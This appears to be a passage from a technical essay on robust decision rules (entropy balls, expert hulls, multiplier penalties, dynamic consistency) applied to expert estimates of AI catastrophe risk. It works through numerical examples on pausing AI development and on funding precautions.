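Relative-entropy balls and expert hulls differ in shape when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose an analyst distinguishes no harm, severe harm with a loss of 20, and extinction with a loss of 100. Experts A and B disagree about all three probabilities. A ball around the average of their estimates needs a radius of 0.056 nats to include both estimates.

| Distribution | No harm | Severe harm | Extinction | Expected loss |
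|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| Expert B | 79.0% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 7.3 |
| Average of A and B | 88.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Worst case in the ball | 79.9% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 10.3 |

The worst case in the hull is B's distribution. The worst case in the ball has twice B's probability of extinction, and no weighted average of the experts' views matches it, since an average that puts severe harm at 12.2 percent puts extinction at only 2.6 percent. In the hull, extinction and severe harm can only become more likely together, in proportions set by the experts' answers. The ball also contains distributions in which extinction becomes much more likely and severe harm only slightly more so. These raise the expected loss more, because the loss from extinction is five times the loss from severe harm.

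Centering the ball elsewhere reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) addresses the general problem of finding the smallest ball that covers a set of distributions. The smallest ball that covers A and B has a radius of 0.045, and its center gives A a weight of 57 percent. The worst case in this ball still has a 6.6 percent probability of extinction and an expected loss of 8.8.

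Suppose a precaution costing 9 would prevent all harm. A and B both think it costs too much, because their expected losses without it are 0.7 and 7.3. The maxmin rule also rejects it over the hull, but accepts it over the ball around the average, even though every expert consulted would reject it.

This cannot happen with a hull, because the distributions under which a given act is best form a convex set, as *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) points out. An act that every expert considers best is therefore also best for every weighted average of the experts. Mudekereza recounts that Brunnermeier and coauthors proposed a rule based on unanimity alone in 2014, under which a planner should prefer one policy to another only if it does better under every belief in the hull. Under that rule, the planner rejects the precaution at a price of 9 but cannot rank the two options at a price of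 5, which A would refuse to pay and B would accept.

The case for overruling unanimous experts depends on whether anyone can explain how they might all be wrong in the direction of the worst case. In this example, the explanation would concern escalation. If some harm occurs, the probability that it is extinction is 3 percent according to A, 19 percent according to B, and 39 percent in the worst case. The analyst can ask the experts what normally stops a severe AI accident from becoming irreversible, and whether they have tested that assumption. If they have good reasons to think that escalation is rare, the 7.9 percent should have little influence on the decision. The hull's worst case needs no such inquiry, because B can defend it.

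The sets can also give different verdicts on which harm to prevent. Suppose one safeguard prevents only severe harm and another prevents only extinction. Under the experts' average, each safeguard leaves an expected loss of 2.0.

| Safeguard | Worst loss left, hull | Worst loss left, ball |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents severe harm | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Prevents extinction | 3.4 | 4.3 |

If the safeguard against extinction costs 2 units more than the safeguard against severe harm, the maxmin rule over the hull favors preventing severe harm, by 3.9 to 5.4. Over the ball, it favors preventing extinction, by 6.3 to 8.2. A decision maker who treats the experts' disagreement as the full extent of the uncertainty will spend less on preventing the worst outcomes whenever even the most worried expert thinks them unlikely.

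### Verdicts that no expert would support

A hull can also lead to choices that are hard to justify by anyone's beliefs. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* states that in some decisions the group's minimax act is best only for a distribution outside the hull.

A simple case has two kinds of harm, accident and misuse, each with a loss of 50. One expert puts the probability of accident at 20 percent and misuse at 2 percent, and another reverses the figures. A developer can adopt a free safeguard against accidents, adopt a free safeguard against misuse, or pause at a sure loss of 6. Each safeguard leaves an expected loss of 1 according to one expert and 10 according to the other, so pausing has the best worst case. But whatever weights the developer gives the experts, one of the safeguards leaves an expected loss of at most 5.5. Pausing is best only if both harms are likely, for example at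 15 percent each, and no weighted average of the two experts' estimates makes both that likely. If the developer can toss a coin to choose between the safeguards, the worst-case expected loss falls to 5.5, and pausing no longer has the best worst case.

Averaging may also discard the experts' agreement that events are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps that both experts consider independent. One expert puts each step at 20 percent, and the other puts each at 80 percent. Averaging their distributions puts each step at 50 percent and the catastrophe at 34 percent, not the 25 percent that independence implies. The extra 9 points may be sensible, because seeing one step happen is evidence for the expert who thought it likely. Still, a ball around the average is centered on a distribution that links the steps, and both experts deny that link.

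### Extreme answers and shared errors

The hull and the ball also respond differently when the panel changes. The first panel in the table has twenty experts, whose answers range from 2 to 18 percent and average 10 percent. The next two rows add one person to it, and the last row describes a panel whose members nearly agree.

| Panel | Top of the hull | Top of a ball of radius 0.1 around the mean |
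|---|---|---|
| Twenty experts, 2–18%, mean 10% | 18% | 25.7% |
| The same, plus one answer of 90% | 90% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus one answer of 0% | 18% | 25.0% |
| Twenty experts, 9–11%, mean 10% | 11% | 25.7% |

Adding one alarmed respondent raises the top of the hull fivefold, while adding one skeptic does not change it. More respondents can widen a hull but never narrow it, so the maxmin rule becomes more cautious as a survey grows, even if most of the new respondents see little danger. This seems a serious defect when organizers recruit through referrals or open nominations, because the verdict then depends on whether a particular person happened to reply.

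The ball resists extreme answers even when they are well founded. If the person who said 90 percent has found a flaw in the argument that reassured the other twenty, the average gives that discovery a weight of one twenty-first. It is better to read the reasons behind an extreme answer than to let it decide the verdict or to average it in. If the reasons hold up, the analyst can repeat the calculation with that person's estimate as the reference. The ball also loses its resistance if the analyst makes it large enough to cover everyone's answer. To include 90 percent, a ball around the new mean of 13.8 percent needs a radius of 1.47, and it then runs from zero to 90 percent.

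The last row shows the opposite weakness of the hull. Each expert's error is partly personal and partly shared by the whole panel, and the spread of their answers reflects only the personal part. So experts with the same blind spots can agree closely and still be far off. The hull from 9 to 11 percent leads us to refuse a precaution that costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100. If the experts agree completely, the hull is a single point, as though the estimate were certain.

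After discussion, the answers in a Delphi panel may converge because the members have shared evidence or because they defer to confident colleagues. The hull shrinks equally in both cases. A ball of fixed radius does not shrink, which protects against deference but does not reflect any real gain in knowledge.

The ball also does not reflect how much the experts disagree. Its upper end is 25.7 percent both for the panel whose estimates range from 2 to 18 percent and for the panel whose estimates range from 9 to 11 percent. Wide disagreement among informed people is a reason to trust their average less, so a decision maker who uses a ball should set a larger radius when the panel is divided, but keep it above zero even when the panel agrees.

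### Precautions with catastrophic risks of their own

So far the precautions have removed a danger at a known cost. Many proposals for AI would instead replace one catastrophic risk with another. A pause by careful developers might let careless ones take the lead, for example. Suppose that proceeding carries a 10 percent risk of a loss of 100, while pausing carries a 5 percent risk of the same loss and costs 7 more. The worst-case expected losses are:

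| Radius | Proceed | Pause | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | Proceed |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 15.4 | Proceed |
| 0.1 | 25.7 | 24.3 | Pause |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 44.8 | Pause |

The choice changes at a radius of about 0.03 nats. If the pause were completely safe and had a loss of 12, its expected loss under the reference would be unchanged, but the choice would change at 0.002 nats. The maxmin rule usually favors precautions, but much less strongly when the precaution leaves a catastrophic risk, because the decision maker then has to doubt both risk estimates.

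The smaller risk also grows by a larger factor. At a radius of 0.1, the 5 percent risk becomes 17.3 percent, about 3.5 times as large, and the 10 percent risk becomes 25.7 percent, about 2.6 times as large. This is because a small ball adds an amount roughly proportional to the event's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks more slowly than p. Halving p from 10 to 5 percent lowers the standard deviation by only 27 percent, from 0.30 to 0.22.

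The ball makes pausing look less effective in relative terms, since pausing cuts the worst-case risk by a third instead of half, but more effective in percentage points, since the gap between the risks widens from 5 points to 8.4. The verdict depends on the gap in points, because pausing is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 7 points. For risks well below one half, a ball generally widens the gap between a larger risk and a smaller one, which favors the act with the lower risk.

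The same inflation can rule out a precaution whose only drawback is speculative. Suppose that doing nothing brings a sure loss of 1, and that a free precaution would avoid this loss but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100. The expected loss from the precaution is 0.0001. At a radius of 0.1, its worst-case expected loss is 1.2, so doing nothing is the better choice under the maxmin rule. Opponents of almost any AI policy could use this argument, since it is easy to think of an unlikely way that a policy might end in disaster. An analyst who applies a ball to such side effects needs a smaller radius for them or a reason to take them seriously.

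Experts' hulls have no built-in tendency to inflate small risks by a larger factor. If one expert puts the risks of proceeding and pausing at 12 and 6 percent, and another puts them at 8 and 4, their averages are the 10 and 5 percent in the example. In the hull's worst case, both risks are 1.2 times their averages. The worst losses are 12 for proceeding and 13 for pausing, so the rule selects proceeding, which both experts also favor. An expert who thinks a pause halves the risk favors pausing only if the risk of proceeding exceeds 14 percent.

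The ball's calculation also finds a separate worst case for each act. If a single mistake affected both estimates and multiplied both odds of catastrophe by 3.11, the risk of proceeding would again be 25.7 percent, but the risk of pausing would be only 14.1 percent. Pausing would then have an expected loss of 21.1 instead of 24.3. Before relying on a narrow verdict like the one at 0.1 nats, the decision maker should ask whether an error in the estimate for proceeding would also affect the estimate for pausing.

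### Combining a hull with a penalty

A decision maker who worries about both disagreement among the experts and errors they share can start from each expert's distribution separately and allow for departures from it.

*Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) develops this idea for economic models. It calls a model structured if it has few parameters and a substantive motivation. It surrounds the structured models with unstructured ones, which need no motivation and only have to be statistically close to a structured one. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) supplies the axioms and describes the unstructured models as a "protective belt".

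When the method is applied to a panel, each expert's distribution becomes a structured model. That term is generous for a bare survey answer, but it fits an expert who has worked out a causal account. Every other distribution carries a penalty of θ times its relative entropy from the nearest expert. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the calculation reduces to computing the penalized loss θ ln E[exp(L/θ)] with each expert's probabilities and taking the highest result.

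With the three outcomes above and a θ of 100, skipping the precaution has a penalized loss of 0.8 under A's distribution and 10.0 under B's. The rule uses the larger figure, so it accepts a precaution that costs 9. The 10.0 comes from a tilted version of B's distribution that gives extinction a probability of 9.6 percent. The expected loss under that version is 13.4, from which the penalty deducts 3.4.

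The rule responds to both disagreement among experts and errors they may share, so agreement reduces the caution without eliminating it. For a yes/no catastrophe with a loss of 100 and a θ of 114, the panel that ranges from 9 to 11 percent gives a penalized loss of 16.4, compared with 11 for the hull. The panel that ranges from 2 to 18 percent gives a penalized loss of 25.7.

### The axioms in plain words

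Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a decision maker with two rankings of acts. The inner ranking expresses what the decision maker can defend in the light of the models, and may leave some acts unranked. The ranking that governs choice has to be complete, because in the end the decision maker must do something. The main conditions are:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistency | If the inner ranking favors an act, choose accordingly. |
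| Caution | Choose a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the inner ranking puts the act at least level with it. |
| Objective coherence | If every model is certain that two acts have the same result, be indifferent between them. |
| Subjective coherence | If a sure outcome beats what an act would be worth under some model, it also beats the act. This holds for the models and their averages, and for no other distribution. |
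| Monotonicity | If one act dominates another for a set of models, it still does after some of the models drop out. |
| Separability | An act that is better in the light of each model separately is better in the light of all of them. |

The inner ranking must also satisfy weak certainty-independence, the axiom discussed earlier for variational preferences, and technical conditions on continuity and a preference for hedging. The axioms hold exactly when the decision maker penalizes each distribution by some divergence from the nearest model and then assumes the worst. The divergence need not be relative entropy. With half the chi-square divergence, for example, the penalized loss for B is the expected loss plus the variance divided by 2θ, or 9.3 when θ is 100.

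Each axiom affects the example. Objective coherence makes the penalty infinite for any distribution that allows something a model rules out, so here too an outcome that every expert excludes stays excluded. Subjective coherence makes the penalty positive for every distribution other than the model. Caution determines the verdict on the precaution that costs 9. Going without it is better under A's distribution, but adopting it is better under B's once misspecification is taken into account. The inner ranking therefore does not order the two options, and caution selects the precaution, whose cost is certain.

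The theory also explains when a decision maker may overrule unanimous experts. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call someone neutral toward misspecification if they always follow the models' unanimous expected-utility ranking, and prove that within their framework such a person must use the plain maxmin rule over the models. Rejecting the joint advice of A and B therefore shows a concern about misspecification. Strengthening weak certainty-independence to Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence would also require the decision maker to use the plain maxmin rule.

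With relative entropy, however, the decision maker never goes against unanimous experts on a simple bet. If every expert thinks one event is at least as likely as another, the decision maker is willing to bet on it rather than the other for the same prizes. So if two safeguards cost the same and differ only in how likely they are to prevent a particular catastrophe, the decision maker follows the experts' shared ranking. The decision maker can depart from it only when the acts differ in some other way, such as cost.

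### Limiting the influence of one expert

Caution makes the verdict sensitive to extreme answers again, as it is with the hull. In the three-outcome example, A's views do not affect the penalized loss. In the yes/no panel, adding the respondent who said 90 percent raises the penalized loss to 93. Mudekereza, whose opening example is a policymaker listening to AI experts who contradict each other, finds that requiring a planner to use the entire hull does not produce a compromise between beliefs.

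Without the caution axiom, the decision maker can combine the experts' penalized losses in less extreme ways, most simply by averaging them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret an expert's weight in this average as the probability that the expert's distribution is the best approximation to the truth. It cannot be the probability that the expert is right, because the decision maker suspects that all the experts are wrong.

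Hansen and Sargent describe two intermediate rules in their textbook chapter. One limits the weights to a chosen set and takes the worst case within it. The other lets the weights vary freely but charges a separate penalty, with its own parameter ξ, for moving them away from their starting values. For A and B, with equal starting weights and a θ of 100, the loss from going without the precaution depends on the rule as follows:

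| Rule | Loss without the precaution |
|---|---|
| Expected loss under the average of A and B | 4.0 |
| Average of the penalized losses | 5.4 |
| Penalty on the weights, ξ = 10 | 6.4 |
| No expert's weight above 70 percent | 7.2 |
| Maxmin over the hull | 7.3 |
| Higher of the two penalized losses | 10.0 |
| Maxmin over the ball of radius 0.056 | 10.3 |

A precaution costing 7 fails under the first three rules and passes under the last four. The two experts' answers and the losses are the same under every rule, so the range from 4.0 to 10.3 comes entirely from how the decision maker treats those answers.

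Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, also limit the weights on models. They start with a probability distribution over models, distort it according to the decision maker's aversion to ambiguity, and collect the averages that the distorted weights allow. For a yes/no event, the result is an interval that widens as the aversion increases. They use relative entropy only in a separate step that guards against misspecification.

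One such distortion caps each expert's weight at a fixed multiple of its original value. If the earlier experts who answered 2, 10 and 30 percent start with equal weights and no weight can exceed one half, the interval runs from 6 to 20 percent, compared with 2 to 30 for the hull. For the panel of twenty-one with one answer of 90 percent, a cap of three times an equal share limits each weight to one seventh. The top of the interval is then at most about 28 percent, even if all the remaining weight goes to experts who answered 18. The cap limits the extreme respondent's influence without ignoring their answer, and the separate step still allows for a mistake that all twenty-one have made.

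## Revising the neighborhood when evidence arrives

The decisions considered so far are made once, on the evidence available at the time. But evidence about AI keeps arriving, and a decision maker who uses a ball can revise the ball in two ways. She can apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the old ball, or she can update only the reference and draw a new ball of the same radius around the result.

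Suppose the reference estimate is 10 percent and the radius is 0.1. Suppose also that a warning sign appears with probability 60 percent if a catastrophe is coming and 20 percent if not, and that the decision maker trusts both figures. Seeing the sign then triples the odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before.

| | Lowest | Reference | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.09% | 10% | 25.7% |
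| After it, every member of the old ball updated | 0.28% | 25% | 50.9% |
| After it, new ball of radius 0.1 | 7.8% | 25% | 45.7% |

Suppose also that a precaution costing 48 becomes available after the warning and would prevent a loss of 100. Under the maxmin rule, she takes the precaution if she has updated the old ball, since 50.9 is more than 48, and refuses it if she has drawn a new ball.

Before the warning, she can compare taking the precaution if the sign appears with never taking it. If a catastrophe is coming, the first plan has an average loss of 68.8, because the sign fails to appear 40 percent of the time. If none is coming, its average loss is 9.6. At a probability of 25.7 percent, the worst case for both plans, the expected loss is 24.8 under the first plan and 25.7 under the second, so she plans to take the precaution if the sign appears. If she draws a new ball when it does,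 she abandons that plan, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

Updating every prior in the old ball preserves this plan but not every plan. In the earlier release decision, a developer who did this released the system after an alarm, contrary to the best plan.

### Dynamic consistency and rectangular sets

Economists call preferences dynamically consistent if they rule out such reversals. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) states the condition as an axiom. If two plans are the same up to now, and one will be at least as good as the other tomorrow whatever the news, that plan must be at least as good today. Without the axiom, a theory of choice also has to explain how a person's present and future selves settle their conflicts.

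Epstein and Schneider prove that someone who follows the maxmin axioms at every date is dynamically consistent exactly when she updates every member of her set by Bayes' rule and the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, combining one member's probabilities for tomorrow's news with other members' beliefs after each piece of news always gives a member of the set. She can then find a plan's worst case by working backward from the worst belief after each piece of news, so tomorrow's worst case is the one she already used in today's calculation.

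The ball in the example is not rectangular. A prior of 25.7 percent becomes 50.9 percent after the warning, and a prior of 0.09 percent becomes 0.05 percent if no warning appears. A rectangular set would have to contain a distribution that gives both results, but no single prior does.

Requiring consistency can change which bet someone prefers at the start, as Epstein and Schneider show with one of Ellsberg's urns. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Suppose a bettor thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue. He prefers a bet on "blue or green", which wins with a known probability of two thirds, to a bet on "red or green", which might win only half the time. Then he learns that the ball is not green. Red now has a probability of at least 40 percent and blue of at least 33 percent, so he switches to "red or green". Enlarging his set of probabilities until it is rectangular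 removes the reversal, but only by making him prefer "red or green" from the start, because its worst-case probability is then one half and that of "blue or green" is four ninths. Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

### Balls over whole histories

A decision maker who also doubts the link between the warning and the catastrophe would center the ball on the joint distribution of the two. Before any news, the upper probability of catastrophe is still 25.7 percent. If she updates every member of this ball after the warning, it rises to 72.9 percent.

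The increase comes from distributions that make the warning less likely. Its probability is 24 percent under the reference, and lowering this to 16 percent uses only 0.019 of the 0.1 nats allowed. By the chain rule, the relative entropy between the updated distribution and the updated reference is multiplied by the warning's probability, so the remaining 0.081 nats allow it to be as large as 0.505 nats.

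For rarer news, the updated risk can be as high as 100 percent. Suppose the sign appears 15 percent of the time before a catastrophe and 5 percent of the time otherwise. It still triples the odds, but its reference probability is only 6 percent. Lowering that to 1 percent takes 0.033 nats, and making catastrophe certain after the sign takes another 0.014. The total is less than half the radius, so the updated set includes certain catastrophe. Hansen and Sargent prove that this happens for any news, even reassuring news, with a reference probability below 1 − exp(−η), which is 9.5 percent at a radius of 0.1.

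Epstein and Schneider note that an entropy ball over histories is not rectangular, and they recommend enlarging it until it is. They distinguish the models a person considers possible from the larger set that represents her choices. They know of no unintuitive choice that results from the enlargement, though they cannot prove there is none. Treating catastrophe as certain after rare good news seems to be such a choice. Hansen and colleagues call the enlargement "immense", and Hansen and Sargent show that in continuous time the enlarged set includes every alternative their framework can represent, most of which would fail Good's plausibility test.

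### Three ways to keep to a plan

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, attribute the time inconsistency to letting the imagined opponent revise the probability of news that has already arrived. They see little appeal in this, and instead carry forward only the part of the radius that the original worst case left for the future.

For the plan of never taking the precaution, the worst case raises the warning's probability from 24 to 30.3 percent, and the radius divides as follows:

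0.010 + 0.303 × 0.154 + 0.697 × 0.062 ≈ 0.100

The first term measures the change in the warning's probability. The other two are the relative entropies that remain with and without a warning, each weighted by the probability of that case. After the warning, the decision maker therefore draws a ball of radius 0.154 around 25 percent. Its upper end is 50.9 percent, the same as when she updated every member of the original ball.

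The drawback is that she must commit to a leftover radius that depends on her plan. Suppose the precaution costs 30 and she plans to take it after a warning. With the ball around the joint distribution, this plan has a worst-case loss of 22.9, compared with 25.7 for never taking the precaution. But her loss after a warning is then 30 whatever happens, so the worst-case distribution doesn't distort her beliefs at that point, and the leftover radius is zero. When the warning comes, going without the precaution has an expected loss of only 25, so she drops the plan. Hansen and Sargent's argument for consistency assumes that the order of moves doesn't matter, which, as shown earlier, can fail for an all-or-nothing choice.

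They concede that the remaining radius depends on events that could have happened but did not, and reply that other economic models, such as habit formation models, also let the past shape preferences. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* presents a stricter version, in which the decision maker fixes both the worst-case model and the decision rule at the start and never reconsiders them. A government would find it hard to bind its successors to either version for decades.

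Penalties avoid the problem. Multiplier preferences are dynamically consistent because the penalty per nat stays the same however much relative entropy earlier periods have used. With a θ of 114, going without the precaution after a warning has a penalized loss of 34.3, so the decision maker would pay up to 34.3 for the precaution once the warning has come, and would plan beforehand to pay the same. Hansen and Sargent later chose a penalty for this reason when they allowed for several models, all of them possibly wrong. Like Watson and Holmes's theorem on coherent updating, this result does not extend to a fixed radius. The drawback of a penalty is the dependence on the stakes described earlier.

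A third approach limits relative entropy separately in each period, which makes the set rectangular. Epstein and Schneider suggest drawing a ball, at each step, around the reference's prediction for the next one. Drawing a new ball after the warning causes no reversal if the decision maker expected to draw it. She values the precaution at 45.7 from the beginning and never plans to pay 48.

This approach becomes very pessimistic if every period has the full radius. With a radius of 0.1 for the warning and another 0.1 for what follows, the upper probability of catastrophe before any news is 30.2 percent instead of 25.7. If the 10 percent risk is spread evenly over 75 years, at 0.14 percent a year, a new ball of radius 0.1 every year allows an annual risk of up to 4.1 percent, which compounds to 96 percent by 2100. Dividing the radius equally among the years lowers the total to 24.5 percent.

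The analyst has to choose these limits in advance, and equal limits exclude a large error concentrated in one year. Hansen and Sargent object that realistic errors often call for limits that vary with circumstances, and that the theory leaves the analyst to decide how they vary. They also ask why anyone would be more committed to a schedule of limits than to a leftover radius. In AI regulation, a practical reason is that officials can publish a schedule, and their successors can apply it without knowing which worst case the original plan was meant to guard against.

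### Whether the radius should shrink

No AI catastrophe has happened so far, and each further year without one is mild evidence that the risk is low. The table shows the probability of catastrophe in the years remaining until 2100, if the annual risk is constant under every member of the original ball. The "matching radius" is the relative entropy of the updated upper end from the updated reference.

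| | Reference | Top of old ball, updated | Matching radius | Top of new ball, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 25.7% | 0.100 | 25.7% |
| After 5 quiet years | 9.4% | 24.2% | 0.094 | 24.7% |
| After 60 quiet years | 2.1% | 5.8% | 0.023 | 11.1% |

Bayes' rule shrinks the radius very slowly during a quiet period, whereas after the warning it raised the radius to 0.154. Over five quiet years, updating the old ball gives nearly the same result as drawing a new one with the same radius. Keeping the radius fixed for sixty years is too cautious, because the reference falls while the higher estimates remain just as credible relative to it.

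Even this slow decline may be too fast, because it follows from assuming that the danger is the same every year. Many people expect most of the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. If all the risk lay after 2040, quiet years before then would be no evidence about it, so neither the reference nor the radius should fall.

### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the degree of caution depend on the record. The decision maker has several models, calculates a penalized value under each, and averages the results using weights that she updates by Bayes' rule. The penalty parameter θ changes too. After t periods, she compares the likelihood that her best model gives to the record with the highest likelihood that any model in a broader class gives to it. She then sets

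1/θ = (logarithm of the likelihood ratio)/(c × t)

where c is a constant. If her models explain the data well, the ratio per period is small, θ is large, and she behaves almost like someone who trusts them. If they keep failing, she becomes more cautious.

Lanzani shows that, with a suitable c, this rule has two properties. The decision maker's long-run average payoff is never much below what she could guarantee herself whatever happens. And if her models are nearly right, she loses almost nothing by being cautious, beyond the losses that people with correct models can also suffer when they stop experimenting too soon. In some decision problems, no rule that reacts much more weakly or much more strongly to poor fit has both properties.

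If her behavior settles down and her models still do not fit perfectly, how quickly she reacts also determines which rule she ends up following. A lenient person, who blames most failures on chance, maximizes expected utility under the best-fitting models. A demanding person, who might divide by √t instead of t, applies the maxmin rule to everything her models do not rule out. With Lanzani's rule, she remains concerned about misspecification in proportion to how badly the best model fits.

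Behavior may also never settle. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank's models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that the models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, and the bank returns to the conservative one. An AI developer could go through the same cycle, with successful limited releases encouraging a broader release that its models describe much less well, but the developer might not be able to retreat.

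The rule has a serious weakness for a catastrophe that has not happened, because it treats a quiet record as a good fit even though that record has barely tested the model. A model with an annual risk of 0.14 percent gives a quiet year a probability of 99.86 percent, so the gap in fit between it and any better rival is at most 0.0014 nats. The gap for the model behind the 25.7 percent estimate is also small, at 0.0040. If a catastrophe came in the eleventh year, the first model's average gap would jump about two hundredfold, to 0.29 nats, but by then the caution would be too late. The guarantee about long-run average payoffs doesn't help much either, since it assumes endless repetition, in which a single terrible period has no effect on the average. Lanzani's decision maker also considers only the current period, which sets aside the problem of dynamic consistency.

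The idea is more useful for predictions we can check often, such as the pace of AI progress or the number of minor incidents. Todd's finding that forecasters underestimated progress would justify a larger radius. A good record on minor incidents is a much weaker reason for a smaller radius, as explained earlier.

### Doubting only the prior

Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, want to avoid the pessimism of standard robust control, which they attribute to an adversary whose power is "replenished at every point in time". The annual balls that turned 10 percent into 96 percent show this effect. Blanchet and colleagues also find that, under standard robust control, small changes in the size of the neighborhood greatly change performance, so the size is hard to choose.

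Their adversary acts only once, at the start, changing the prior on an unknown parameter within a relative-entropy ball. It cannot change how events unfold given the parameter. Hansen and Miao make a similar distinction, decomposing relative entropy into a part for the parameter and a part for the future observation. For any fixed policy, the worst prior is again an exponential tilting, but working backward one period at a time no longer finds the best policy. Blanchet and colleagues instead alternate between simulating a policy to estimate its worst case and adjusting the policy to improve it. In tests on an artificial control problem and on portfolio selection with real market data, the method gave robust results without the excessive pessimism.

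The two AI risk models put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 and 18 percent. Starting from equal weights, with a radius of 0.1, this approach lets the weight on the higher-risk model rise to 72 percent. The upper probability of catastrophe is then 13.5 percent, and five years without a catastrophe lower it to 12.7 percent. The result stays moderate, and evidence changes it at the rate Bayes' rule allows. But like any method that uses a ball around the models' weights, this one doesn't protect against a danger that neither model includes.

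It also assumes that the strength of the evidence is known, as the opening example did with its figures of 60 and 20 percent. Nobody has seen which signs precede an AI catastrophe, so such figures are guesses. If the warning only doubled the odds, the upper end of the old ball would be 40.9 percent after updating. If it multiplied them by five, the upper end would be 63.3 percent. That range is far wider than the gap between 45.7 and 50.9 percent, so a decision maker should examine the strength of the evidence before choosing which ball to use.
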